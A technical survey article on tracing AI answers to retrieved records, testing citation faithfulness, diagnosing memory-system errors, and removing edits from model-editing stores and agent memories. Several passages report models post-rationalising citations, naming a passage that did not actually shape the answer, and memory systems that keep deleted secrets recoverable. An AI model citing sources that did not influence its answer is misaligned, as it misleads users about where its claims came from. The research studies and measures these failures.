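A text record can be connected to an answer in three ways. The search program may have retrieved it, which a log can show with certainty. The answer may cite it. Or the record may have caused the answer, meaning the model would have answered differently without it. A record can be retrieved or cited without having caused the answer.

Some systems choose their citations after writing the answer. *MegaMem* (2026), a retrieval system for very large text collections, uses a separate step to pick the documents that support its finished answer. This cut the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing answer quality. A shorter list is easier to check, but a document can support an answer without having influenced it.

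*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. The paper calls it post-rationalisation when a model settles on an answer and then looks for a passage to cite. The researchers tested for this in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite sources, by copying statements from its answers into other documents and checking whether it cited those documents.

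Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model first answered a question from five passages. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

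The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. Without the added words, the rate was zero because the prompt was identical to the original and the model always produced the same output for the same prompt.

The control mattered more when the researchers added words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answer cited the altered passage at least once in 79% to 90% of cases, but it cited the same passage in 100% of cases without the added words. The high rate therefore came from how the researchers had chosen the passages and is not strong evidence of post-rationalisation.

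They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web dataset. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

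After the change, the cartoon summary does contain the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this more charitable reading of the results but did not check by hand how often it applies. Either way, the citation shows where the wording appears, and deleting the cited record may not change the answer.

### Removing a record and asking again

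A more direct test is to remove a record from the prompt, ask the question again and compare. For a record r in the set of retrieved records R, its effect on an answer a is

Effect(r) = P(a | question, R) − P(a | question, R without r)

If the model answers "Okafor" 95% of the time with the record and 5% without it, the record has an effect of 0.90.

Research on agent memories uses versions of this test. *ConMem* (2026) answers each question with and without a stored memory, using the same model settings and leaving earlier conversation out of both runs. It judges separately whether the memory changed the answer and whether the answer was good, because quality can vary for reasons unrelated to the memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of unsafe answers from agents with memory, normally attributes an unsafe answer to the memory if an unsafe phrase appears in a retrieved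 record but not in the user's message. When there is enough computing power, it also runs the agent with an empty memory, and attributes the unsafe answer to the memory only if the answer from this second run is safe. The second run tests whether the record influenced the answer, since a matching phrase shows only how it could have.

The extra run takes time. In *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for agents, a score based on wording took a median of 6.7 milliseconds, while one based on counterfactual comparisons took 67.0 milliseconds. Across 1,905 questions, the wording score had a correlation of 0.447 with whether the search had found the evidence it needed, compared with 0.493 for the counterfactual score. The wording score was almost as informative about retrieval, but this does not show that it would be as good at finding the record that caused an answer.

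The removal test can mislead when two records contain the same fact. Suppose the store holds Reyes's edit and a colleague's note, both naming Okafor:

| Records in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both | Okafor |
| Edit only | Okafor |
| Note only | Okafor |
| Neither | Lind |

When two records each support the same answer, removing only one doesn't change the answer, so testing records one at a time would miss both. The operator has to remove them together. Testing every combination of n records takes 2ⁿ runs, so ContextCite, a widely used attribution method, tests a random sample of combinations and fits a simple model to estimate each record's effect.

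Random sampling of words can also produce a false result. Suppose the model answers "Okafor" 70% of the time with a record and 60% without it. In a single pair of runs, there is a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that it answers "Okafor" with the record and something else without it. The record would look decisive even though it raised the probability by only ten percentage points. Repeating each run many times solves this. Making the model always choose its most likely word does too, but it hides small effects.

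Results also depend on what replaces the removed record. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model on questions about well-known people and things. With no passages, the model answered 83.7% correctly. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer any of 147 questions. The instructions differed slightly, because the model with passages was told to answer only from them, and evidently did. An operator who wants to predict the effect of deleting a record should therefore let the search program replace it as it normally would, and keep the usual instructions.

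The test can also mislead when the base model learned the fact in training. If its training text reported Okafor's appointment, the assistant may answer "Okafor" with or without the record. The test then correctly shows that deleting the record would not change the answer, but the model may still have used the record when it was present and relied on its weights only after the record was removed.

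Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that a model can produce the same text from its training or from a retrieved document, so an answer that matches the document is not evidence that the model used it. They look for signs in the model's internal activity that it saw the text in training, but this does not establish which source a particular answer came from.

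### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

A replacement test can distinguish the two routes. The operator changes "Okafor" to an invented name, such as "Adeyemi", everywhere in the retrieved records and asks again. If the model answers "Adeyemi", it is using the records, and if it still answers "Okafor", it is relying on its weights.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method to study citations. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it in the passages with a false one. They tested six models on 800 questions each. Among the claims they could classify, the share that still gave the original value ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family, the share generally rose with model size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion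 parameters.

These rates also give a rough idea of how often an edit in the prompt fails, because a corrected record also contradicts the weights. The rates depend on how believable the change is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer gave the new value but also included the original and a warning that the source looked wrong. A tester should therefore choose a plausible replacement.

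Replacing every copy is also important. An early version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original date in a heading and appear to be relying on its weights. Changing the titles too roughly halved the measured rates.

The replacement test shows that the removal test can be misleading. For 220 of the claims from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model could produce the original value without any passages, so removing them would have suggested that they played no part in these answers. Yet when the researchers changed the value in the passages, the model followed the passages in 191 of the 220 cases.

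Citations did not show which answers came from the weights. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims that kept the original value still had a citation. Abbas and colleagues then tried an automatic checker, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. Its AUROC averaged 0.51. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random pair of claims in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

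The paper's explanation is that a model answering from its weights picks a passage that agrees with what it wrote. That may often be true in normal use, but it doesn't fit this test well, because no passage still contained the original value. The checker evidently missed conflicting numbers. Searching the cited passage for the claimed value would have caught all 35 such claims from the 7-billion-parameter model and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the cited claims that did come from the passages. Searching the cited record for "Okafor" is therefore a worthwhile first check on an edit, though it can't help when the record and the weights agree.

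Methods that remove passages did only a little better than the checker. Removing one passage at a time averaged an AUROC of about 0.61 across the six models. ContextCite, which the researchers ran on one model with 64 random combinations per claim, scored 0.51. The researchers think these methods score low because removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer, while replacing a value forces the model to choose between two answers.

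The best methods, which averaged 0.79, compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages at the exact word where the disputed value appeared. Measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than guessing, so a system that monitors the model only while it answers will miss this signal. Even the best method was too inaccurate for automatic warnings, since at most 45% of its flags were right. It mainly detected whether the model had already learned the fact, not whether the model relied on what it had learned.

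Replacing a name in every record shows whether the model is following the records, but not which one. To find out, the operator can give each record a different name, such as "Adeyemi" in the edit and "Castellan" in the colleague's note. But the records originally agreed, so this test shows which one the model follows when they conflict, and it may have used a different one for the original answer.

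### Finding the stage where a memory system went wrong

Even when an operator knows which record caused a wrong answer, the mistake may have started earlier. An assistant that keeps its own notes writes records from conversations, merges them with older ones, retrieves some of them and then answers. If it says the governor took office in May when the user said March, any of these stages could have introduced the error.

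*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) turns a memory system's operations into a graph that shows how information moved, changed or disappeared. It uses a separate, stronger model, which is given the right answer, to find the decisive error. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model that built the memory diagnose its own mistakes without being given the right answer.

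Jiang and colleagues began with 467 wrong answers from an assistant that remembers conversations containing text and images. They replaced the output of each stage with a correct version and checked whether the answer became correct. This traced 394 of the errors to a stage. Retrieval accounted for 34% of these, writing for 18% and updating for 10%, so 62% of the traced errors began before the model started to answer.

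The researchers also planted errors in records and followed them through later merges. A planted wrong value caused a wrong answer in 45% of cases, compared with 2% when they only reordered the sentences of the same records. In 97% of these wrong answers, the model quoted the altered record as evidence. The citation correctly identified the record, but it also made the wrong answer look well supported.

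This experiment also measured two of the problems with the removal test. A planted wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points over the control when no other record or image held the correct fact, but by only 10 points when another source did. The researchers then restored the original fact behind each of 267 wrong answers. In 209 cases the answer became correct again. Another 55 cases were random changes or also happened in the control, and the remaining 3 answers stayed wrong. Without these checks, the researchers would have explained about a fifth of the failures incorrectly.

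MemDoctor works backwards from the answer. The model lists up to four facts that the question requires and looks for each one in the records it was shown. If all the facts are there but support a different answer from the one given, the answering stage was at fault. If a fact is missing, the system searches lower-ranked records, and finding it there suggests that retrieval was at fault. The system then searches earlier versions of the records, and if the fact is in one of them, an update lost it. If the fact is nowhere, or is wrong in every version, the system attributes the error to the writing stage and rewrites the record from the original conversation. It accepts the location the model gives for a fact only if the fact is there.

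Checking the stages separately made a large difference. When an early version prompted the model to read the whole history and name the faulty stage in one step, it picked the answering stage 74% of the time. Repairs based on those diagnoses worked no better than prompting the model to answer again more carefully.

The full system raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6% on 1,711 questions. It corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong, because it has no way to detect which answers need repair. In a separate test with 247 planted errors, it identified the right stage in 67% of cases, but only when it was allowed up to five attempts and given feedback when its answers were still wrong.

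Planted wrong values were especially hard to find. Without feedback, the model identified no error in two thirds of these cases, because the record was clear and the answer matched it. A mistaken edit is similarly hard to detect from the store alone. The record naming Okafor is well formed, all its versions are consistent, and the assistant quotes it accurately. Someone has to compare the record with outside evidence, such as the draft press release named in the edit log, to discover the mistake.

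## Removing one edit from a codebook, a set of adapters or an additive memory

After tracing a wrong answer to a stored edit, an operator would naturally delete the edit's entry. This cleanly undoes the edit only if the edit has its own entry and making it changed nothing else in the store. Many editing systems fail one of these conditions because they save space by letting edits share entries, adapters or columns of a matrix.

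### How GRACE adds, expands and splits entries

GRACE makes an edit when the model gets a question wrong. It takes the question's vector at the chosen layer, finds the nearest existing key and measures the distance d between them. Call that key's radius ε and the starting radius for new entries ε₀. The algorithm that Hartvigsen and colleagues published then applies one of three rules:

| Rule | When it applies | What GRACE does |
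|---|---|---|
| Add | d > ε + ε₀, or the codebook is empty | Creates an entry at the question's vector with radius ε₀ |
| Expand | d ≤ ε + ε₀, and the nearest entry has the same answer | Creates no entry, and increases the nearest entry's radius to ε + ε₀ |
| Split | d ≤ ε + ε₀, and the nearest entry has a different answer | Creates an entry, and sets both radii to d/2 |

The areas around the new key and the old key would just touch if the keys were ε + ε₀ apart. If the keys are closer than that and their answers agree, one entry can serve both questions. If the answers disagree, GRACE divides the gap equally between the two keys.

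### Deleting an entry without undoing the edit

The following example is derived from the published algorithm, but Hartvigsen and colleagues did not run it. To keep the arithmetic simple, each question's vector is a single number, and the starting radius is 1.

Edit A makes "Okafor" the answer to "Who governs the central bank?", a question located at 0. The codebook is empty, so GRACE adds entry A with radius 1.

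A second edit assigns the answer "Okafor" to "Who chairs the rate-setting committee?", which is at 1.5. Because that is within 1 + 1 = 2 of entry A and the answer is the same as A's, GRACE expands A's radius to 2 instead of creating a new entry.

Edit B sets "Varga" as the answer to "Who chairs the audit committee?" This question is at distance 1.8 from entry A, within the limit of 2 + 1 = 3, but its answer differs from entry A's. GRACE therefore creates entry B and cuts both entries' radii to 0.9, half the distance between them.

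Edit B then turns out to be a mistake, and an operator deletes entry B:

| Question | Position | Before edit B | With edit B | After deleting entry B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs the central bank? | 0 | Okafor | Okafor | Okafor |
| Who chairs the rate-setting committee? | 1.5 | Okafor | Varga | Base model's answer |
| Who chairs the audit committee? | 1.8 | Okafor | Varga | Base model's answer |

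The rate-setting question had the right answer before edit B. After that edit, the question matched entry B, because the question is at 1.5, much closer to B at 1.8 than to A at 0. Deleting entry B does not restore the right answer. A's radius is still 0.9 and no longer covers the question, so the base model answers "Lind". The rate-setting edit is lost, although nobody removed it or found anything wrong with it. A list of entries would not show the loss, because this edit never had its own entry.

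The last row shows a different problem. Before edit B, A's radius of 2 also covered the audit question, so the model wrongly answered "Okafor". That may be why someone made edit B. An exact rollback would bring this wrong answer back, so the operator might prefer the base model's answer. But using it would be a new decision about the audit question, and the log should record it as one.

The paper's text describes a slightly different expand rule from the one in its algorithm, in which the radius increases far enough to include the new question. With that rule, A's radius would grow to about 1.5 instead of 2, but edit B would still cut it to 0.9 and the rate-setting edit would still be lost.

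Zhu, Lan and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Initializing and Retrofitting Key-Value Adaptors for Traceable Model Editing* that GRACE's expand operation can make it impossible to withdraw an edit properly, although they did not test GRACE. Hartvigsen and colleagues likewise concluded from tests with held-out questions that updating the codebook "can have big ripple effects".

Abdulla and colleagues define exact deletion as restoring the store's earlier state. They list GRACE among the methods that meet this definition because deleting an entry brings back the unedited layer for that entry's key. This holds for the audit question above, but the example shows that GRACE does not meet the definition, because A's radius was 2 before edit B and is 0.9 after the deletion.

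GRACE meets the definition when someone deletes the latest edit and that edit used the add rule. How often edits use that rule depends on the data. In the codebook that stored 1,000 edits in 137 keys, at least 863 edits had no entry of their own to delete. When almost every edit had a different answer, nearly all edits had their own entry, though some may still have shrunk a neighbour's radius.

### Restoring radii or rebuilding the codebook

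If the log recorded A's earlier radius, the operator can set it back to 2 after deleting entry B, provided no later edit has changed it. Suppose edit C has since put a different answer at −1, which is within 0.9 + 1 of entry A. GRACE will have set both entries' radii to half the distance between them, 0.5. Without edit B, A's radius would have been 2 when edit C arrived, and GRACE would still have reduced it to 0.5. Restoring the saved value of 2 therefore doesn't recreate the codebook that would have existed without edit B.

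A more reliable remedy is to start with an empty codebook and replay every edit in the log except the unwanted one. This also works for edits without an entry. Replaying the example without the rate-setting edit leaves A with a radius of 1, which edit B then reduces to 0.9. Replaying it without edit A creates a separate entry for the rate-setting question at 1.5. Edit B is only 0.3 away, so both entries end up with a radius of 0.15, and the rate-setting edit will probably not apply to most rewordings of its question.

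Rebuilding is fast at the sizes researchers have tested. GRACE averaged 0.13 seconds per edit on GPT2-XL, so replaying all 1,392 edits from that experiment would take about three minutes. However, GRACE initializes each new value randomly, so retraining gives slightly different vectors. If the log contains the old values, the software can reuse them and recompute only the radii. It has to train a new value only when an edit that used to share an entry now needs its own.

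The replay should also skip any edit that the model no longer needs. While edit B was active, someone may have noticed that the model answered the rate-setting question with "Varga" and entered "Okafor" again. With edit B removed, the codebook already answers that question correctly. GRACE makes an edit only when the answer is wrong, but a replay without that check would apply the duplicate and expand A's radius from 2 to 3.

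### EasyEdit's rollback command

EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for many editing methods, added a command for undoing GRACE edits in March 2024. The command takes one line of code, and the toolkit's instructions recommend it for undoing one edit without losing the earlier ones. The developers said then that they would gradually add other methods, but two years later the instructions still listed only GRACE.

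By default, EasyEdit identifies an edit by its new answer. To undo the governor edit, an operator would enter "Okafor", which is also the answer in the rate-setting edit. This is convenient if the appointment fell through and every "Okafor" edit should be removed. If only one edit is wrong, the answer doesn't distinguish it from the other, so an identifier from the edit log would be safer.

The instructions do not mention restoring neighbouring radii. Deleting an entry could cause the loss in the example above, so an operator who uses the command should afterwards compare the radii of nearby entries with those in the log.

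### Adapters and keys that stay fixed

GRACE's difficulties come from changing old entries to make room for new ones. SoLA, which Luo and colleagues presented in March 2026, never changes an entry after creating it.

For each edit, SoLA trains a new LoRA adapter while the base model and all other adapters stay frozen. It stores the vector for the question's last token as a key and links that key to the adapter. Every key has the same fixed matching threshold, which was 0.01 in the experiments. When a question arrives, the first edited layer finds the nearest key. If the distance is below the threshold, SoLA switches on that key's adapter in all the edited layers. Otherwise the base model answers alone.

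To undo an edit, the operator deletes its key. An adapter trained on several questions can have several keys, and the operator must delete all those that belong to the edit. The remaining entries should then be the same as if nobody had made the edit. There is no radius to restore because the threshold never moved, and no later adapter depends on the deleted one because each adapter trains on the base model's output without the others' contributions.

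Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on five questions. They edited all five, deleted the keys for four and kept the fifth:

| Question | Base model | After editing | Key deleted? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the 1905 Tsetserleg earthquake | 20 February 1905 | 9 July 1905 | Yes | 20 February 1905 |
| Constellation of the star Nu Cancri | Hydra | Cancer | Yes | Hydra |
| Date of the 2015 Bahrain Grand Prix | 6 April 2017 | 19 April 2015 | Yes | 6 April 2017 |
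| Position held by Charles-Joseph Coursol | Positioning | Mayor of Montreal | Yes | Positioning |
| An actor in *Blow Dry* | Jim Carrey | Alan Rickman | No | Alan Rickman |

All four original answers came back, including the meaningless "Positioning", and the remaining edit still worked. This result is consistent with the design, but five questions are far too few to estimate how often rollback fails.

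EasyEdit's command was available two years before SoLA, which is further evidence against the paper's claim that SoLA is the first reversible editor.

A much larger test had already appeared in July 2025, when Zhu and colleagues published iReVa, an editor that adds new keys and values beside those in one of the model's layers. It trains the new keys and values for one edit at a time, then freezes them. Only the key that best matches the question can take effect, and only if the match exceeds a fixed margin.

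Zhu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT2-XL. For each edit, they switched off its keys and asked its question again. The answer changed in 98.02% of cases and matched the base model's answer in 93.03%.

Most of the answers that did not change may come from edits that had never worked, since about 2% of iReVa's edits failed to produce the new answer. The roughly 700 answers that did not return to the original are harder to interpret because the other edits were still active during each test. With the best-matching key switched off, the next best may have passed the margin and supplied its own answer. In that case, the removal worked, but a different edit misfired. Comparing each result with a model that had only the other 9,999 edits would have distinguished these cases from failed removals, but Zhu and colleagues compared it with the base model.

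They too say they are the first, in this case to attempt a test of withdrawing edits, which may be true of published tests. But they also write that other editors could not be tested this way because their edits are untraceable, even though EasyEdit's command for GRACE was already more than a year old.

SoLA improves on GRACE by keeping old entries fixed. iReVa had already done this, so it is fairer to credit SoLA with bringing the approach to LoRA adapters.

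Keeping edits separate takes more storage. After 10,000 edits, iReVa had added about 80 million numbers to GPT2-XL, or roughly 5% of the model's size. The time to generate 256 tokens rose only slightly, from 5.40 to 5.65 seconds. iReVa needs a separate key and value for each token of an answer, an average of 2.69 pairs per edit in this dataset, so undoing one edit usually means removing several entries.

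### Stores that mix edits together

Other editors keep the base model's weights frozen but let edits share parts of the store, so an operator can't remove one edit by deleting a part that only it uses.

*MELO* (2023) groups edits into clusters. It matches a question to the nearest cluster centre and switches on the linked LoRA adapter. In one set of experiments, each adapter block was trained on 100 edits, so deleting such a block to remove the Okafor edit would also remove the other 99.

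MELO's cluster centres also move as new edits arrive. Suppose a centre is at 1, the average of three edits at 0, 1 and 2. Removing the edit at 2 should move the centre to 0.5, but the software can correct the centre only if it has kept the individual positions. Even then, other edits may have joined the cluster only because its centre was at 1.

Moving centres can also make a system retrieve a different adapter for a question from the one it assigned during editing. Luo and colleagues counted these mismatches in MELO, using a dataset of US Supreme Court documents that the model had to sort by topic. Mismatches increased with the number of centre updates, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited documents.

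The test varied the number of updates by changing the cluster radius, so it does not isolate the effect of moving centres. *MELO* had already reported that larger radii cause more conflicts between clusters and more forgotten edits. MELO also did nearly as well as SoLA in the main comparison on these documents, with 96% accuracy against 97% on edited documents and 92% against 95% on unedited ones. Any mismatch is still a problem for rollback, because an operator who deletes the adapter named in the log may leave in place the one that now produces the answer.

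*ELDER* (2024) shares adapters between edits more extensively. A small trained network scores the adapters in a common pool for each question, and the system combines the highest-scoring ones. Training encourages the system to use similar combinations for questions with the same meaning, which helps edits work on reworded questions. But the governor question might use adapters 2 and 5, while a question about a museum's director uses adapters 5 and 7. Deleting adapter 5 would damage both edits. Restoring an old copy of adapter 5 would erase whatever later edits had added to it.

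WISE trains groups of edits into separate pieces of a side memory and then merges the pieces. If merging averages them, a number that is 0.4 in one piece and 0.2 in another becomes 0.3, and nobody can recover the two originals from that. An operator who has kept copies of the pieces can merge them again and leave one out, but this removes every edit in that piece, and a piece usually holds many.

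*MEMOIR* (2025), a more recent editor unrelated to the agent memory of the same name, comes closer to separating edits. It adds a matrix and stores each edit in a subset of the columns. The question's activations determine which columns it uses. For Llama 3, the matrix has 14,336 columns, so 1,000 edits must overlap if each uses 15 columns or more. The overlap does little harm to ordinary use. After 1,000 edits, accuracy on the first 100 was still close to 90%. But clearing the columns that hold the Okafor edit would also erase any parts of other edits stored there.

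With any of these systems, an operator can restore the old answer by making a second edit. An EasyEdit demonstration uses WISE, among other methods, to change a model's answer about the US president from Biden to Trump and back. Changing it back presumably takes another edit, since EasyEdit's rollback command supports only GRACE.

Editing back requires the operator to know the old answer, and it leaves both edits in the store. The second edit may also cover fewer questions than the first. The model might answer "Lind" when someone asks who governs the central bank but still name Okafor when the question is worded differently.

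### Subtracting an edit from an additive memory

An additive memory also combines all its edits in one matrix, C, but its registry keeps the key k, value v and coefficient β of each one. To delete edit m, the system subtracts its term:

C_new = C_old − β_m k_m v_mᵀ

What remains is exactly the sum of the other terms. A query s retrieves Cᵀs, so the deletion changes the result by

C_newᵀs − C_oldᵀs = −β_m (s·k_m) v_m

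Deleting entry m changes a query's result by a multiple of the deleted value v_m. The size of the change depends on how similar the query is to the deleted key k_m, and a query perpendicular to k_m gets the same result as before. When the query is the key k_j of a remaining entry, the change is −β_m (k_j·k_m) v_m. If all keys and values have length one and β_m is 1, the length of this change equals the absolute value of the similarity between the two keys.

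Suppose a memory holds two edits. The governor edit has the key (1, 0) and the value for "Okafor". The deputy governor edit has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value for "Brandt". Both coefficients are 1, and the keys have a similarity of 0.6. Deleting the governor edit has these effects:

| Query | Result before deletion | Result after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 1.0 × Okafor + 0.6 × Brandt | 0.6 × Brandt |
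| Deputy governor | 0.6 × Okafor + 1.0 × Brandt | 1.0 × Brandt |

Rolling back the governor edit should also change the deputy governor's result, although Abdulla and colleagues call this change a collateral effect. Before the governor edit, the deputy query returned only the Brandt value. Deleting the edit removes the interference and restores that result.

Restoring the matrix is not enough to restore the old answer to the governor query. After the deletion, the memory still returns a weak Brandt value, and if the system used it, the model might name the deputy as governor. "Lind" returns only if the system detects that the memory has no good match and lets the base model answer. TANSAR's threshold on the transparency index is meant to make that decision.

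Subtraction also relies on an accurate registry. If the true coefficient is 1.0 but the registry lists 0.9, a tenth of the edit stays in the matrix. If the software subtracts the same edit twice, the matrix contains a negative copy of it, which pushes results away from "Okafor".

Rounding can leave a much smaller difference. In the deletion tests, the formula above matched the measured changes to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But the speed tests used 32-bit numbers, which are precise to only about seven digits, so adding and then subtracting an edit may alter the last digits of some matrix entries. This is very unlikely to affect an answer, but it could make a byte-for-byte comparison fail, and the errors can build up over many edits. Recomputing the matrix from the registry now and then would clear them.

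### How much a deletion changes other entries

Abdulla and colleagues measured the effect on neighbouring entries in memories with 1,024 artificial keys of 1,024 numbers each. They made 50 deletions for each of three types of key:

| Type of key | Median change in other entries | Change in the most similar entry | Similarity of the most similar entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unrelated | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.11 |
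| Grouped by topic | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.38 |
| Grouped by topic, then centred | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.35 |

The last two columns are averages over the deletions. An entry's decoded value is the stored value closest to the vector that the memory returns for it. No deletion changed the decoded value of any other entry.

A similarity of 0.38 produced a measured change of 16.1%, not 38%, because the change is measured relative to the whole returned vector, which contains a lot of interference from other entries. For keys grouped by topic, the entry's own value contributes 1 to the squared length of that vector and interference contributes about 4.2. The length is therefore about √5.2, or 2.28, and 0.38/2.28 is about 17%. Centring the keys reduces the interference to about 2.6 and the length to 1.89, and the same calculation then gives about 19%.

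This explains why centring made the change in the most similar entry look larger even though the keys had become less similar. It also means a small percentage is not necessarily a good sign, because any single deletion looks minor in a noisy memory.

No decoded value changed, which is more reassuring, but the test queried each entry with its exact key. A reworded question produces a vector between several keys, where a small change is more likely to alter which value is closest.

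Abdulla and colleagues also prove that a deletion can't invalidate their guarantee that the memory will decode a given entry correctly. The guarantee covered every entry when the stored values were all perpendicular to one another, but its conditions were too strict to cover any entries when the values were random, even though the memory still decoded at least 98% of those correctly. So for random values, the evidence that deletion is safe comes from the 150 trial deletions, not the proof.

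The effects of several deletions add up. Suppose an operator removes three edits that relied on the draft press release, all of which store the value for "Okafor". If each key has a similarity of 0.3 to the deputy governor's key, the deputy's result changes by 0.9 in total. The operator can predict this by comparing the keys to be deleted with all the others. They can also test the most similar entries before and after the deletion.

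TANSAR's design limits these side effects further. The system chooses a chain of facts that answers the question and passes only the terms for those facts to the language model, rather than the full result. If the deleted edit was not in the chain, removing it leaves the vector passed to the model unchanged. But deleting the edit also removes the fact from the graph and updates the links around it, which could lead the system to choose a different chain. The deletion tests measured only the matrix, so they do not show how often that would happen.

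## Removing an edit from a text store, and what stays behind

Removing an edit from a text store is simplest when the edit is a single record and nobody has written anything else based on it. Once an operator deletes that record, the search program can no longer add it to the prompt, so the base model answers "Lind" again.

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, tested whether searches still return deleted records in five vector databases, which find records by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. In each of 270 trials, they made sure that a query returned a particular record as the top result, deleted the record by its identifier, and ran the query again. The deleted record never appeared in the top 40 results. On the three cloud databases, they waited two to five seconds before repeating the query because deletions take time to spread. A query sent sooner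 might still retrieve the record.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, also tested an assistant's answers after deletion. They gave the assistant secret codes, deleted the messages containing them, and asked for the codes. When the memory held only separate messages, the assistant recovered none of the codes.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that a deleted record keeps influencing searches, but a perfect deletion would produce the same evidence. After they deleted the first result, the average vector of the top five moved, and in 53 of 54 comparisons it moved further than when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. When the first result disappears, the sixth moves up into the top five and changes the average, whereas deleting a record outside the top five usually leaves the average unchanged. The right comparison is with a database that never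 held the record. The researchers treated such a database as unobservable, although they could easily have built one in their local tests. Rebuilding the whole index did not remove the shift, which suggests that the shift came from the record's absence and not from anything left behind.

### Other copies that the assistant can read

The same fact may be in several records, like Reyes's edit and the colleague's note. Similarity to the edit is a poor way for an operator to decide which other records to delete.

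*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) tested deletion on facts about 20 invented people, each described in ten short statements. When the user asked the system to forget one fact, it deleted every message whose similarity to the request was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the model still answered 9% of questions about the facts it was asked to forget, and its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 86%. A threshold of 0.1 removed almost all the facts it was asked to forget but cut accuracy on the others to 26%. The best threshold also depends on the data. At 0.8, the model still answered about 80% of questions about the facts it was asked to forget in this collection, but only 40% in another.

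Memory systems that interpret requests themselves do no better. For *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 long dialogues containing a total of 135 user requests for an assistant to forget something. Each dialogue had a second version with small talk in place of the requests, so that a system that had never stored the fact got no credit for forgetting it. The tests checked whether the system removed the fact, kept unrelated ones, could still learn a similar fact later, and resisted five kinds of indirect or manipulative question.

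None of the six memory systems successfully handled more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) from start to finish. They either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user asked.

A deleted fact can also survive in the current conversation. Ohrimenko describes a user who removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not keep the fact, but then mentioned it again because the chat history still contained it. In an example from Google's Gemini, the user deleted the prompts that mentioned Paris, but the model's replies still contained enough information to infer the city. These are single cases, so they show only that the problem can happen.

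Asking a model to forget facts can even make its answers about them more accurate. Ohrimenko gave two models facts about invented authors, then asked them to remove 40 of these facts while the whole conversation stayed in the prompt. One model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 75% to 70%. The other's rose from 89% to 95%, possibly because each request repeated the fact closer to the question.

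Limiting the prompt to recent messages doesn't solve this either. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model saw only the last five messages, but it could still tell where the user lived after the original message had dropped out, because one of its own replies had included that information.

A system may also save its answers and reuse them when the same question comes in. It could then return "Okafor" without consulting the store. Xu and colleagues list caches among the places where deleted information can survive, so an operator should clear any saved answers when deleting an edit.

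### Summaries written before the deletion

Saleh and colleagues got a very different result when the memory also contained a summary. For each secret code, they ran two copies of the same assistant. One received a message with the code, added it to a summary, and then lost the original message. The other received a neutral message and never saw the code. They then asked each copy for the code in a single direct question.

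With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first assistant gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar names and wording. The assistant that had never seen the code got none right in either set, so the correct answers were not guesses.

But the "summary" was always just all the messages, including the deleted one, joined word for word, so the experiment mostly measured how well the model could read the code back. Nearly all the variation came from the type of secret. In the first set, the model recovered none of the 50 codes split across several messages, but it recovered 136 of the other 150 (91%).

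A real summary may or may not keep the secret, depending on the model that writes it. In experiments by Ameur and colleagues, a small Qwen model read 2,795 turns of conversation and wrote 967 summaries and facts from them, copying 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly. A larger model, working through more conversations, copied 60 of 71. Better summaries are therefore likely to retain more secrets after the original text is removed.

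A search for the exact secret can also miss what remains. In another test, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of each code in separate, labelled records, along with a rule for combining them. No record contained the whole code, but three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, the models never produced the full code, but they usually revealed the other two parts.

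Asking about a deleted secret can put it back in memory, because the system may save the model's correct answer as a new record. Of 76 codes that Qwen had revealed, it repeated 64 in a new session when the system had not saved the answer, and all 76 when it had. Saving the answer made little difference for the other two models. A filter that blocks storage of the exact code prevents this new copy but has no effect on the summary.

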